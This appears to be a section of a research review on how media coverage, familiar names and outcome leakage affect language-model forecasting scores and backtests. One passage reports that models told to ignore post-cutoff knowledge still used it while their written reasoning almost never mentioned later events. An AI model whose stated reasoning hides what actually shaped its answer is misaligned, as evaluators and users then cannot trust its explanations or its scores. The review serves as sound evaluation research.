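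Karkar and Chopra's experiment cannot show whether news helps more on prominent questions than on obscure ones, because they had already removed low-volume markets and compared the remaining questions by category, which doesn't measure coverage. Financial markets get a lot of news coverage, but finance was the models' worst category when they were given no news and still among the weaker ones when they were. Lu gave models up to 30 article summaries for each of 464 Metaculus questions, and 11 of the 12 models scored worse on economics than on politics. Lu suggests this was partly due to the form of the questions, since many economics questions asked whether a figure such as inflation would fall within a narrow range.

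### More articles, higher probabilities

The number of articles a model receives can also affect its forecast, whatever their content. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) had two small open models forecast 500 resolved ForecastBench questions using a search of 17.4 million news articles. To keep out later news, they limited the search to articles a web crawler had collected by the forecast date. In the unmanipulated runs, the mean forecast was 0.20 when the model received no documents and 0.46 when it received three to five, although only 15% of the questions resolved to yes.

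Events with more coverage may be more likely to happen, so the comparison alone doesn't prove the articles raised the forecasts. But the same models also answered the same questions without retrieval.

| Forecaster | Mean forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, with retrieval | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.722 |
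| Qwen, with retrieval and a prompt stressing base rates | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.744 |
| Hermes, no retrieval | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes, with retrieval | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.750 |
| Base-rate forecast | 0.15 | 0.127 | 0.500 |

Retrieval made both models better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, as measured by AUC, but it worsened their Brier scores by pushing their probabilities too high. All the versions did worse than a constant forecast of 15%. A stricter article filter and a prompt that stressed base rates and told Qwen to discount speculation together removed much of the overestimation.

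News may push forecasts upwards because journalists write about things that might happen. A rumour that a minister will resign can produce a dozen articles, while the minister staying in office produces none. A model that treats each article as separate evidence will count the same rumour many times. This would reduce accuracy most on widely covered questions about events that rarely happen. If 15% of such events occur, a forecaster who always says 0.46 will have an expected Brier score (0.46 − 0.15)², or about 0.096, higher than one who always says 0.15.

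Qwen and Hermes each had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the best forecasting systems use. GPT-5 improved slightly when given news in Karkar and Chopra's test, which suggests that stronger models may be less easily misled, but researchers would need to measure the upward bias in these models before concluding that it has disappeared.

### Familiar names

A model may also judge news by what it already associates with the people or companies named in it. Glasserman and Lin (2023) tested this in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price in the short term, then asked again with the company's name and products replaced by "Blahblahblah". They simulated buying shares after headlines the model rated good and betting against them after headlines it rated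 bad, holding each position for about a day.

The researchers used two sets of headlines. They collected one from the web, covering 6,723 companies with a median market value of $2.59 billion. The other came from Thomson Reuters and covered 678 companies from the S&P 500, with a median of $56.74 billion. The table shows average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021.

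| Headlines and period | Names shown | Names hidden | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad set, 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Large companies, 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Broad set, October 2021 to 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Large companies, October 2021 to 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Glasserman and Lin had expected company names to help in the earlier period, because GPT-3.5 might have memorised what happened to the shares. But hiding the names improved returns. They call this the distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge about a company interferes with its reading of the headline. For example, GPT-3.5 rated it as good news for Facebook that the company did not plan to extend European privacy law globally. When "Blahblahblah" replaced Facebook's name, the model rated the same headline as bad news, which matched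 the 0.6% fall in Facebook's shares the next day.

The result was clearest for large companies, which probably had the most coverage in GPT-3.5's training data. The model also classified their news as good or bad more often. In the broad set after the training cutoff, the companies it judged to have good news had an average market value of $46 billion and those with bad news $70 billion, compared with $32 billion for the rest. The evidence on size is indirect, and the two sets came from different news sources, so size may not explain the whole difference between them. After the cutoff, neither difference in returns was significant at the usual 5% level.

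Other work also finds that models are more likely to give an answer when the subject is well known. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked models for the past revenues of more than 17,000 US-listed companies. For a company with ten times the market value, GPT-4o had about 2.5 times the odds of giving a correct answer, but also about 1.1 times the odds of giving a wrong figure. Both can rise because the model declines to answer less often about large companies. The same tendency could make forecast probabilities too extreme on famous subjects.

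Names can also affect which options a model prefers. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found a statistically significant preference for larger companies in four models, though GPT-4.1 showed almost none. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), a model that ranked genes by their relevance to a type of brain tumour placed famous genes higher and obscure ones lower when it could see their names. Neither result proves that the names made the models less accurate, since a gene may be famous because it matters.

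Lack of familiarity can also introduce bias. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites research by Cao and colleagues, who found that US-trained models were more optimistic about Chinese firms and attributed this to uneven training data. Stereotypes about countries could similarly bias forecasts of conflict.

Later tests of hidden names have not consistently reproduced the distraction effect. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to predict credit-rating downgrades from 2,488 company earnings calls held after its training cutoff. It did better with the original transcripts than with anonymised ones. The researchers explain that a reader may need a company's name to interpret its news. Laying off 10,000 workers, for example, may be a sign of distress at a struggling retailer but of sensible cost-cutting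 at a profitable technology company. Original text also did better in a test on 52,716 news headlines, although the difference was small when the researchers assessed each version separately.

Wu and colleagues' software, however, hid numbers and dates as well as names, and restoring the numbers alone recovered a good part of the lost accuracy. Glasserman and Lin had tried similar software and rejected it because it often deleted important content. The two experiments also used different models, so Wu and colleagues' result does not straightforwardly refute Glasserman and Lin's.

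In work presented at the Universidad de Chile, William Mullins and his co-authors had a language model mask and paraphrase more than 500,000 financial news articles to stop another model from identifying the company. Where this worked, a model's judgements of whether the news was good or bad matched those based on the original text more than 90% of the time, and predicted share returns about equally well. On average, a familiar name may therefore make little difference to how a model judges ordinary financial news, even if it sometimes changes its judgement of a particular headline.

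### What each mechanism predicts

If forecasts depend mainly on what models remember from training, models without search should be more accurate on subjects that appeared often in their training text. The difference should be larger for small models and smaller when the prompt supplies the key facts. If the models are suitably cautious, their weakness on obscure subjects should appear mainly as poor discrimination between events that happen and events that don't.

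If access to evidence matters most, search should help most on subjects that the model recalls poorly but that somebody has written about. The first good article on a local dispute should improve a forecast far more than the hundredth on a presidential election, but search should not help at all where nobody has written anything.

Repetition and rumour should instead lead models with search to give probabilities that are too high on heavily covered questions. These models could at the same time get better at distinguishing events that will happen from events that won't, and a study that reports only Brier scores might miss this improvement. If familiar names distract models, forecasts on famous subjects should also be overconfident, and hiding the names should improve them.

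More media coverage may give a model more evidence but also more noise. These effects could cancel out, so a study could find no relationship between coverage and accuracy even if coverage affects forecasts. Accuracy could also be highest at moderate levels of coverage, where a model has enough evidence without much noise. A study that compared only the most and least covered questions would not detect this.

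Heavier media coverage can make a model more accurate and still lower its crowd-anchored score (the crowd's Brier score minus the model's), because people in the crowd read the news too. For example, if coverage improves the model's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.17 and the crowd's from 0.18 to 0.12, the model's crowd-anchored score falls from −0.02 to −0.05.

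## How tests on past events favour prominent questions

In a backtest, unlike in a real forecast, media coverage can reveal the answer to the model. When a famous politician loses an election, thousands of pages report the result, and some of them may enter the model's training text or turn up in a search that should have been limited to pages from before election day. There may be no such page when a town replaces its chief. A model could therefore score better on prominent questions in a backtest even if it is no better at forecasting them.

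### How answers get into a backtest

A question's presence in a test sometimes reveals its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. Backtests include only resolved questions, and nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can therefore work out that she died. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues, reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset from Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason. The remedy is to keep a question only if researchers could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. This kind of leakage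 depends on a question's wording and deadline, and has no obvious connection with how many people follow the question.

Leakage through search engines probably depends on public attention. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, the top results concerned US politics, although the date had little political meaning before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. One result had the wrong date. Another explained how the Electoral College works, and its high rank makes sense only in light of what happened later. A search for "Yamal" limited to early 2022 returned a discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal in its top five results, when he was 14 and known only to visitors to a Barcelona fans' forum. The ranking of such results reveals who or what later became famous, even if the pages contain no later facts.

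*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often date limits on web searches fail. The researchers took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, searched Google for pages from before each question opened, and had a language model grade about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date limit, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

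Pages with later information get past the date limits for several reasons. A database of missile tests first appeared in 2017, so it passed a limit of November 2021, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. A list of related stories beside an article from 2016 mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A page that gave 2020 as the date of its last update described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal the answer. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

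El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks on 93 yes-or-no questions for which at least one page had revealed the answer. Their model had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read the pages with major leaks. The improvement would be smaller across all questions, since not all of them had leaked answers. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so any misreadings could have affected both steps.

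Search tools designed for AI agents have the same problem. In September 2026, Tao and colleagues recorded what several of these tools returned for open prediction-market questions. After 60 of the questions settled, they repeated the searches with each tool's date filter and gave the results to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated | Brier score |
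|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, date-filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, date-filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

The live figure is above zero mainly because some outcomes were already public and the grading model raised some false alarms. On the study's 144 scored questions, the final market price scored 0.176, and every model did worse. A researcher who relied on Tavily's or Exa's filter would instead have concluded that a fairly cheap model beats the market.

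Neither study compared leakage between prominent and obscure questions. But most of these leaks require someone to update a page, publish a new story or compile a timeline, which people are more likely to do for events that many readers follow.

A model may also have learned the outcome in training, even if the event came after its published cutoff. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked this model when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November, which officials had announced only a week beforehand. The date may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Paleka and colleagues do not estimate how often models have information from after their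 stated cutoffs. They suggest using only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

Questions that researchers write from news reports can also give away their own answers, because news reports mostly describe things that happened. One question in Daily Oracle, a test built from daily news, asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this in advance unless they knew something, so the question suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgement subjective. They also trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any documents. It got more than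 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. The same method reached only 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions.

The Detroit question is about a very obscure news event. Questions written from news reports could therefore make models look better at forecasting little-known events than they are, whereas search results probably introduce the opposite bias. News-based questions also miss subjects that drop out of the news. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so the test is unlikely to include a question about its revenue later that year, even though that question would have been reasonable to ask in 2024.

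### The value of a leaked outcome

Zhang and Stadie derive a formula for how much leakage improves a Brier score. They assume that leakage moves a model's forecast part of the way from an honest forecast towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w) · P_honest + w · Y

P_honest is the probability that the model would have given using only legitimate information, and Y is the outcome (1 or 0). The extraction weight w is the fraction of the distance to the outcome that the forecast moves. If w is 0, nothing has leaked, and if w is 1, the model simply reports what happened. Subtracting Y from both sides gives:

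P − Y = (1 − w) · (P_honest − Y)

Leakage therefore shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w. Let b be the honest error, (P_honest − Y)², which is the Brier score the model deserved on that question. Its actual score is (1 − w)² · b, and the inflation is the difference between the two:

inflation = b − (1 − w)² · b = b · w(2 − w)

Suppose an honest forecast gives an event a 20% chance and the event happens, so b is 0.64. If the press covered the event heavily and w is 0.5, the model will forecast 60% and its score will improve by 0.48. If the press barely covered it and w is 0.05, the model will forecast 24% and its score will improve by only 0.06. The table also includes an event with an honest forecast of 90%.

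| Honest forecast | Coverage of the outcome | w | Forecast with leakage | Honest Brier score | Brier score with leakage | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Heavy | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | Slight | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | Heavy | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.90 | Slight | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

Leakage inflates a model's test score substantially only when the outcome was surprising and the model learned it from its training text. If the model would have predicted the outcome anyway, having seen it barely raises the score. Close elections are a particular concern because they are hard to predict and a great deal is written about them.

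A model's score can improve with even a vague memory of the outcome. The Brier score squares the error, so the first part of a move toward the outcome improves the score most. Moving a forecast halfway to the outcome brings 75% of the maximum gain, and moving it 30% of the way brings 51%.

The same arithmetic shows how leakage could distort a study of salience. Without leakage, a model might have a Brier score of 0.20 on both prominent and obscure questions. If w is 0.3 on every prominent question and 0.03 on every obscure one, the backtest will give scores of 0.098 and 0.188. The obscure questions will look almost twice as hard, although the model forecasts both equally well.

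This formula for leakage assumes that w lies between 0 and 1, which rules out misleading leaks, such as an early report of a ceasefire that never took effect. The formula also doesn't include coverage, so the claim that w rises with coverage is plausible but needs its own evidence. Large models may learn the outcomes of fairly obscure events too, since Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored most facts even from little-read Wikipedia pages. However, a stored outcome causes leakage only if the model uses it in the forecast.

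### An experiment with planted answers

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie created leakage deliberately. They trained two copies of an open Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text, mixed with artificial news-style documents about ForecastBench questions that had resolved before April 2026. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy but omitted them for the other. Both copies gained the same background knowledge, so a difference between their scores should come from the leaked answers.

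The experiment covered 988 questions, after the researchers removed those the original model already answered confidently and correctly. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents. With no documents, the copy of the model trained on outcomes had no advantage (−0.003). One document improved its Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The estimated w rose from 0.24 with one document to 0.42 with 64.

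Because the researchers assigned the number of documents at random, the result cannot be due to prominent events being easier to forecast. The experiment is therefore the best available evidence that more text about an outcome leads to more inflation. The first 16 documents added more inflation than the next 48, which suggests diminishing returns. But 64 documents is far less than the coverage of a national election, and the experiment used one base model and a light form of additional training. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed the separate Hubble project, in which researchers inserted test questions and answers into a model's original training text. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point with one copy of a question, 21 points with 16 copies and 40 points with 256. Those questions tested knowledge and reasoning about ordinary situations, not forecasting.

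The formula also predicts more inflation on questions where the copy that had not seen the outcomes made larger errors. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into fifths by the size of this error. With 64 documents, inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. They checked the formula on each fifth with 16 and with 64 documents, and its predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of the ten cases. It missed by the most in the hardest fifth, where it predicted more inflation than occurred. The copy trained on outcomes had moved about halfway to the answer on easier questions, but only 16% of the way on the hardest.

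Sorting questions by how badly a model did on them can exaggerate this pattern, because some of those errors are bad luck that the other copy will not share. Zhang and Stadie therefore also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. With 64 documents, inflation was then 0.068 in each of the two more predictable thirds and 0.053 in the most uncertain third, where the formula predicted 0.127. With 16 documents, the most uncertain third showed no inflation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that inflation grows with the amount of text, but much weaker evidence that it is concentrated on questions that were hard to predict.

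### Leakage or recency

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that it memorised the outcomes. But a model also has a legitimate advantage on events close to its cutoff. A model with training text up to December 2025 will have current information about party leaders and pending bills in January 2026. By July, much of that information will be out of date, so the model's forecasts will become less accurate even if none of the outcomes were in its training text.

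Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones. It may have done better on the earlier questions only because its knowledge was fresher, with no leakage. Or it may have scored 0.18 on them without leakage, which improved its score by 0.06. The scores fit both explanations equally well. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, the scores are compatible with any inflation from zero to 0.88 (1 minus the observed score). Collecting more questions doesn't narrow this range, because each new question has the same ambiguity.

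Even if a model scores equally well on questions from before and after its training cutoff, leaked answers may have raised its score on the earlier ones, because those questions might have been harder.

Zhang and Stadie demonstrated the problem by applying the usual check to questions whose answers the models could not have memorised. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the crowd-anchored score. When they restricted all five models to the same period, from March to July 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant, because the original differences had come from the lengths of the periods.

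The effect of recency probably depends on salience as well. A model's training data will contain far more text from shortly before the cutoff about the US Senate than about a provincial council, so the model has more recent knowledge that can go out of date. A larger drop in accuracy on prominent questions after the cutoff therefore doesn't prove leakage either. This ambiguity affects the before-and-after pattern by trading volume in the Polymarket study by Li, Li and Cong, discussed later.

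Separating leakage from recency requires outside information. One source is the cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually, but memorised outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at that date suggests leakage. Another source is a comparison model that cannot have been trained on the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge goes out of date in the same way. If the audited model's advantage on earlier questions is larger than the comparison model's, the excess estimates the leakage.

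### An audit of leading models

Zhang and Stadie looked for a jump at the cutoffs of four leading models, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. The last column gives the smallest effect that each test had a good chance of detecting.

| Model | Training cutoff | Jump at cutoff | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
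| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

None of the jumps was statistically significant. But the comparison models had cutoffs in January 2026, so they could have memorised some of the same outcomes, which would hide leakage in the models under test.

Zhang and Stadie had a cleaner comparison for GPT-5.5, because ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that earlier OpenAI models made in live tests. Compared with these, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). When Zhang and Stadie matched the forecasts more closely by how far ahead they were made, the jump was 0.108. They read this as a sign of leakage at the cutoff, but not as evidence that OpenAI intended it.

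The estimated jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the same method produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where there was no cutoff. The estimate also doesn't mean that leakage improved the model's score on every earlier question by that amount. In the experiment with planted answers, the same kind of test gave a jump of 0.052 when the true average inflation was 0.024. Most of the planted answers were "no", so the model had also learned to predict "no" more often. This did little harm before the cutoff but made its forecasts worse afterwards, when more of the answers were "yes", which increased the jump.

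The researchers also tested five models, including Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M3, using GPT-5 for comparison. All five did better on questions that resolved before July 2025 than on later ones, by 0.006 to 0.060. After subtracting GPT-5's advantage on the earlier questions, the researchers found no significant sign of leakage in any of the five. Qwen3.5's apparent advantage, for example, fell from 0.060 to 0.020.

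These results do not rule out leakage. The smallest effects the last test could reliably detect were between 0.046 and 0.098, so it could have missed leakage worth 0.04. That is more than the margin of about 0.033 by which the best Claude model in the Polymarket study beat the base-rate forecast. The audit also did not compare prominent and obscure questions. That would take even more data, because leakage would have to be estimated separately for each group.

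### Keeping answers out of the test

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore information from after the forecast date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models on 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff and 276 after every cutoff. Human forecasters had found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but the models did much better on the earlier group. The researchers then told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If this had worked, the gap should have almost disappeared, but it shrank by only 48%.

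The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that heavy coverage makes events such as elections harder for a model to ignore. If so, the instruction removes leakage mainly from the less prominent questions, which could make comparing them with prominent ones even less fair. But the study did not measure coverage, and the topics differ in other ways. For example, it may be easier to remember who won an election than whether a company's revenue passed some threshold.

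Reading the models' reasoning does not solve the problem. Models with special training in reasoning made no reference to later events in 98.8% of their written explanations, yet their gap between the two groups of questions was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. Some of the remaining gap could reflect general knowledge of 2023 and 2024 rather than memorised outcomes, but the method failed either way because the models had instructions to ignore both.

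Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, reached a similar conclusion at the Bank of Russia by a different method. They asked models to forecast US interest rates, inflation and growth from figures in the prompt, and otherwise to use only knowledge from before a cutoff date years earlier. They then moved the current date in the prompt far into the future and kept the figures and the cutoff the same. A model that followed the instruction should have given the same forecasts, but none of the models they tested passed. These statistics are among the most widely reported in the world, so the test does not show whether models would find it easier to ignore obscure ones.

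*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proposes checking a model's claims instead of relying on it to follow an instruction. The paper's system, TimeSPEC, looks for claims in the model's reasoning that nobody could have known on the forecast date, and makes the model rewrite its answer using only claims that pass this check. This should catch a model that cites a result from after that date. It may be less effective when a memorised outcome influences which legitimate facts the model mentions.

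Researchers can correct for leakage by comparing the tested model with a clean one, but a suitable comparison model is hard to choose. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the comparison model, their leakage estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055. GPT-3.5's training text ended in 2021, so it had no fresh knowledge of 2025 that could go out of date, and the estimate wrongly included the effect of Qwen3.5's more recent training. A study of salience would need a comparison model whose knowledge ages in the same way on prominent and obscure subjects, and researchers would have to check this separately for each group.

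Frozen document collections reduce leakage through search. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 18.8 million dated news articles and let models search only those published by each forecast date. Changes made to a web page after it was collected therefore don't reach the model. But later information can still leak in, because an article may have the wrong date, and the software that ranks the articles may have learned from later text, as in the "jan 6" example. A frozen collection also doesn't stop a model from recalling outcomes it memorised in training.

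Ye and colleagues kept only Polymarket events that had enough trading on most days, which they say favours questions with sustained attention over obscure ones. They also dropped events that their news collection covered poorly. The remaining 1,568 events therefore cannot show how accuracy changes when little news coverage is available.

Requiring a minimum number of forecasters also favours prominent questions. Paleka and colleagues found that in each month of late 2024, more than half of the Manifold questions that resolved had fewer than 12 forecasters. Some were trivial, but many were reasonable questions that attracted little interest, often because they resolved quickly.

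Live tests remain the most reliable control, although they don't stop a model from copying human forecasts, a problem discussed later. Researchers also can't normally repeat a live test with a newer model. Tao and colleagues partly solve this by recording search results while questions are open and replaying them to models afterwards. A model released after the questions settle may still have been trained on the outcomes, so Tao and colleagues leave such models out of their ranking.

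Live tests can include obscure questions as easily as prominent ones if somebody writes them, but many so far have been too small to compare the two. Tao and colleagues' first set had 144 questions with known outcomes, so dividing them into thirds by trading volume would leave 48 in each group. A few surprising results could then determine which group looked hardest.

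## Accuracy on heavily and lightly traded prediction markets

Few studies can compare a model's accuracy on lightly and heavily traded markets, because many leave out the lightly traded ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops as noise every Polymarket question with less than $50,000 in trading volume, which is about 14 times the median market's volume. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the 512 markets with the highest volume in its main experiment. The Polymarket study by Li, Li and Cong is more useful here because it reports scores for each third of its markets by trading volume.

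### A test on 3,000 questions

The questions came from nine subject areas. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, and two open Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models were not given a search tool or the market price, so the results depend on what they learned in training and how well they reason from it.

About half the questions resolved by the end of 2024, early enough that their outcomes could have entered the models' training text. The other half resolved on or after 30 June 2025. On these later questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which was 0.024 to 0.033 better than the base-rate forecast. The larger Qwen model did not significantly beat that forecast. Newer and higher-tier Claude models did not perform significantly better than older and lower-tier ones.

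Claude Opus 4.6 had a better raw score on the later questions (0.193) than on the earlier ones (0.207), even though it might have memorised the earlier outcomes. The later questions were easier in one respect, because their outcomes were more lopsided. This improved the base-rate forecast's score from 0.233 to 0.215, so the model's lead over it shrank from 0.026 to 0.022. The model's discrimination was also worse on the later questions, with resolution falling from 0.048 to 0.034, but its calibration error roughly halved.

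### Scores by volume

The table gives the Brier scores for the bottom, middle and top thirds by volume. Lower is better.

| Model | Earlier, bottom | Earlier, middle | Earlier, top | Later, bottom | Later, middle | Later, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.177 | 0.214 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.221 | 0.226 | 0.216 | 0.202 | 0.171 | 0.220 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.196 | 0.168 | 0.209 |
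| Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.208 | 0.182 | 0.213 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.247 | 0.217 | 0.229 | 0.214 | 0.207 | 0.228 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.251 | 0.261 | 0.273 | 0.243 | 0.222 | 0.244 |

Every Claude model did better in the top third than in the bottom third on the earlier questions, by 0.005 to 0.026, but worse on the later questions, by 0.005 to 0.019. Li, Li and Cong conclude that prominent events are relatively easy for a model that can remember them and relatively hard when they are new. Qwen 32B shows the same reversal, but Qwen 7B does not. Li, Li and Cong suggest that Qwen 7B was too weak to memorise even prominent events.

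On the later questions, all six models did best in the middle third by trading volume and worst in the top third. If obscure questions were harder for models without search, the bottom third should have had the worst scores. Scores also didn't get steadily worse as volume rose, since they were better in the middle third than in the bottom third. Four of the models also did best in the middle third on the earlier questions, so the newness of the events probably doesn't explain why that third is easier. Noisy search results cannot be the reason, since the models had none.

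The table has no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation shows how large a gap could arise by chance. Suppose 30% of questions end in yes and a forecaster gives every question a 30% probability. The squared error is 0.49 for each yes and 0.09 for each no, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If two random groups each had 500 questions, about as many as each third of the later questions, their mean squared errors would differ by up to 0.023 in 95% of cases. The gaps between the bottom and top thirds of the later questions are all smaller than that.

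The true margin of error is probably wider, because several markets often concern the same event, such as one market for each candidate in an election, and their outcomes are not independent. Mahrous and Di Pietro count about two markets per event on Polymarket on average, and 144 for one event. The four Claude models' results are not independent either. Their squared errors had an average correlation of 0.75 on the later questions, up from 0.53 on the earlier ones, so the models were mostly wrong about the same events.

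The middle third's advantage over the top third is larger, at 0.031 to 0.049 for the Claude models, and harder to attribute to chance. It could still come from the choice of questions.

The table also contains a discrepancy. If the thirds are equal in size, their average should match a model's overall score, but for the Claude models the thirds for later questions average between 0.191 and 0.201, nearly 0.01 above the published overall scores. Li, Li and Cong may have set the volume boundaries using all of a model's questions and only then separated the earlier ones from the later ones. The middle third could then contain more than its share of later questions, which would pull the overall score down. This can't fully explain the discrepancy for Opus 4.6, because its published scores average 0.200 and, with equal thirds across the full set, no division of the earlier and later questions gives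 an average below about 0.201, even after allowing for rounding. The table may leave out some of the easier questions, such as markets with no recorded volume. The discrepancy is about half the size of the largest gap that Li, Li and Cong set out to explain.

The study does not support the claim that obscure questions are harder, but it does little to refute it either, because even its bottom third consists of events that somebody thought worth listing on Polymarket.

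### Memory, or different markets

The study's scores allow a limited further test of the memorisation explanation. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a Claude model with no memory of the outcomes would presumably do at least that well. If a model knew some outcomes for certain and scored 0.25 on the rest, its overall score would be 0.25 times the share it did not know. The Claude models scored between 0.190 and 0.216 on the heavily traded earlier questions, so on this assumption they knew at most 14% to 24% of the outcomes.

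That is surprisingly little for the most traded markets of 2021 to 2024. The models may have stored many more outcomes without using them in their forecasts. But the gap between prominent and obscure markets is also small, so a little memorization could produce it. Knowing the outcomes of another tenth of the markets would improve a score of 0.22 by 0.022, nearly as much as the largest gap in the earlier half of the table.

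Sonnet 4.6 provides another check. If its listed cutoff of January 2026 is right, its training text could have included the outcomes of many of its "later" questions. Memory should then have helped it on prominent later events, making its gap between the top and bottom thirds smaller than that of Sonnet 4.5, whose cutoff was July 2025. The gaps are nearly the same, at 0.018 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.019 for Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet 4.6 gave no usable answer to about 700 of the 3,000 questions, so the two models' thirds contain different markets.

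Li, Li and Cong also varied the buffer between the cutoff and the later questions from 0 to 360 days. The later scores stayed between 0.180 and 0.195 and did not suddenly worsen where memorised outcomes should no longer have been available. Together, these checks do not rule out a small effect of memory, but they provide little evidence of one. Recency could also have affected prominent and obscure markets differently.

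A simpler possibility is that the heavily traded markets of 2021 to 2024 covered different topics from those of 2025 and 2026. In the Mahrous and Di Pietro data, which begin in 2023, about 2% of resolved markets date from before 2025 and 74.3% date from 2026, when the platform was producing short cryptocurrency markets in bulk. Li, Li and Cong took half their questions from before 2025.

The kinds of contract that drew the most trading also changed. When Mahrous and Di Pietro trained their volume-prediction model on markets created before late 2025, it explained only about 1% of the variation in volume among later ones. Letting it relearn which features went with high volume, without changing how it processed the text, raised that to 77%. A reversal between the top thirds of the two periods might therefore reflect a change in the kinds of contract they contain, with no change in how models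 handle prominent events.

### How hard were the questions?

Each third of the questions, grouped by trading volume, needs its own base-rate forecast, because even small differences in base rates could produce gaps of this size. If 29% of lightly traded questions and 34% of heavily traded ones resolved yes, the base-rate forecast would score about 0.206 on the lightly traded questions and 0.224 on the heavily traded ones. That difference of 0.018 is nearly as large as the largest later gap.

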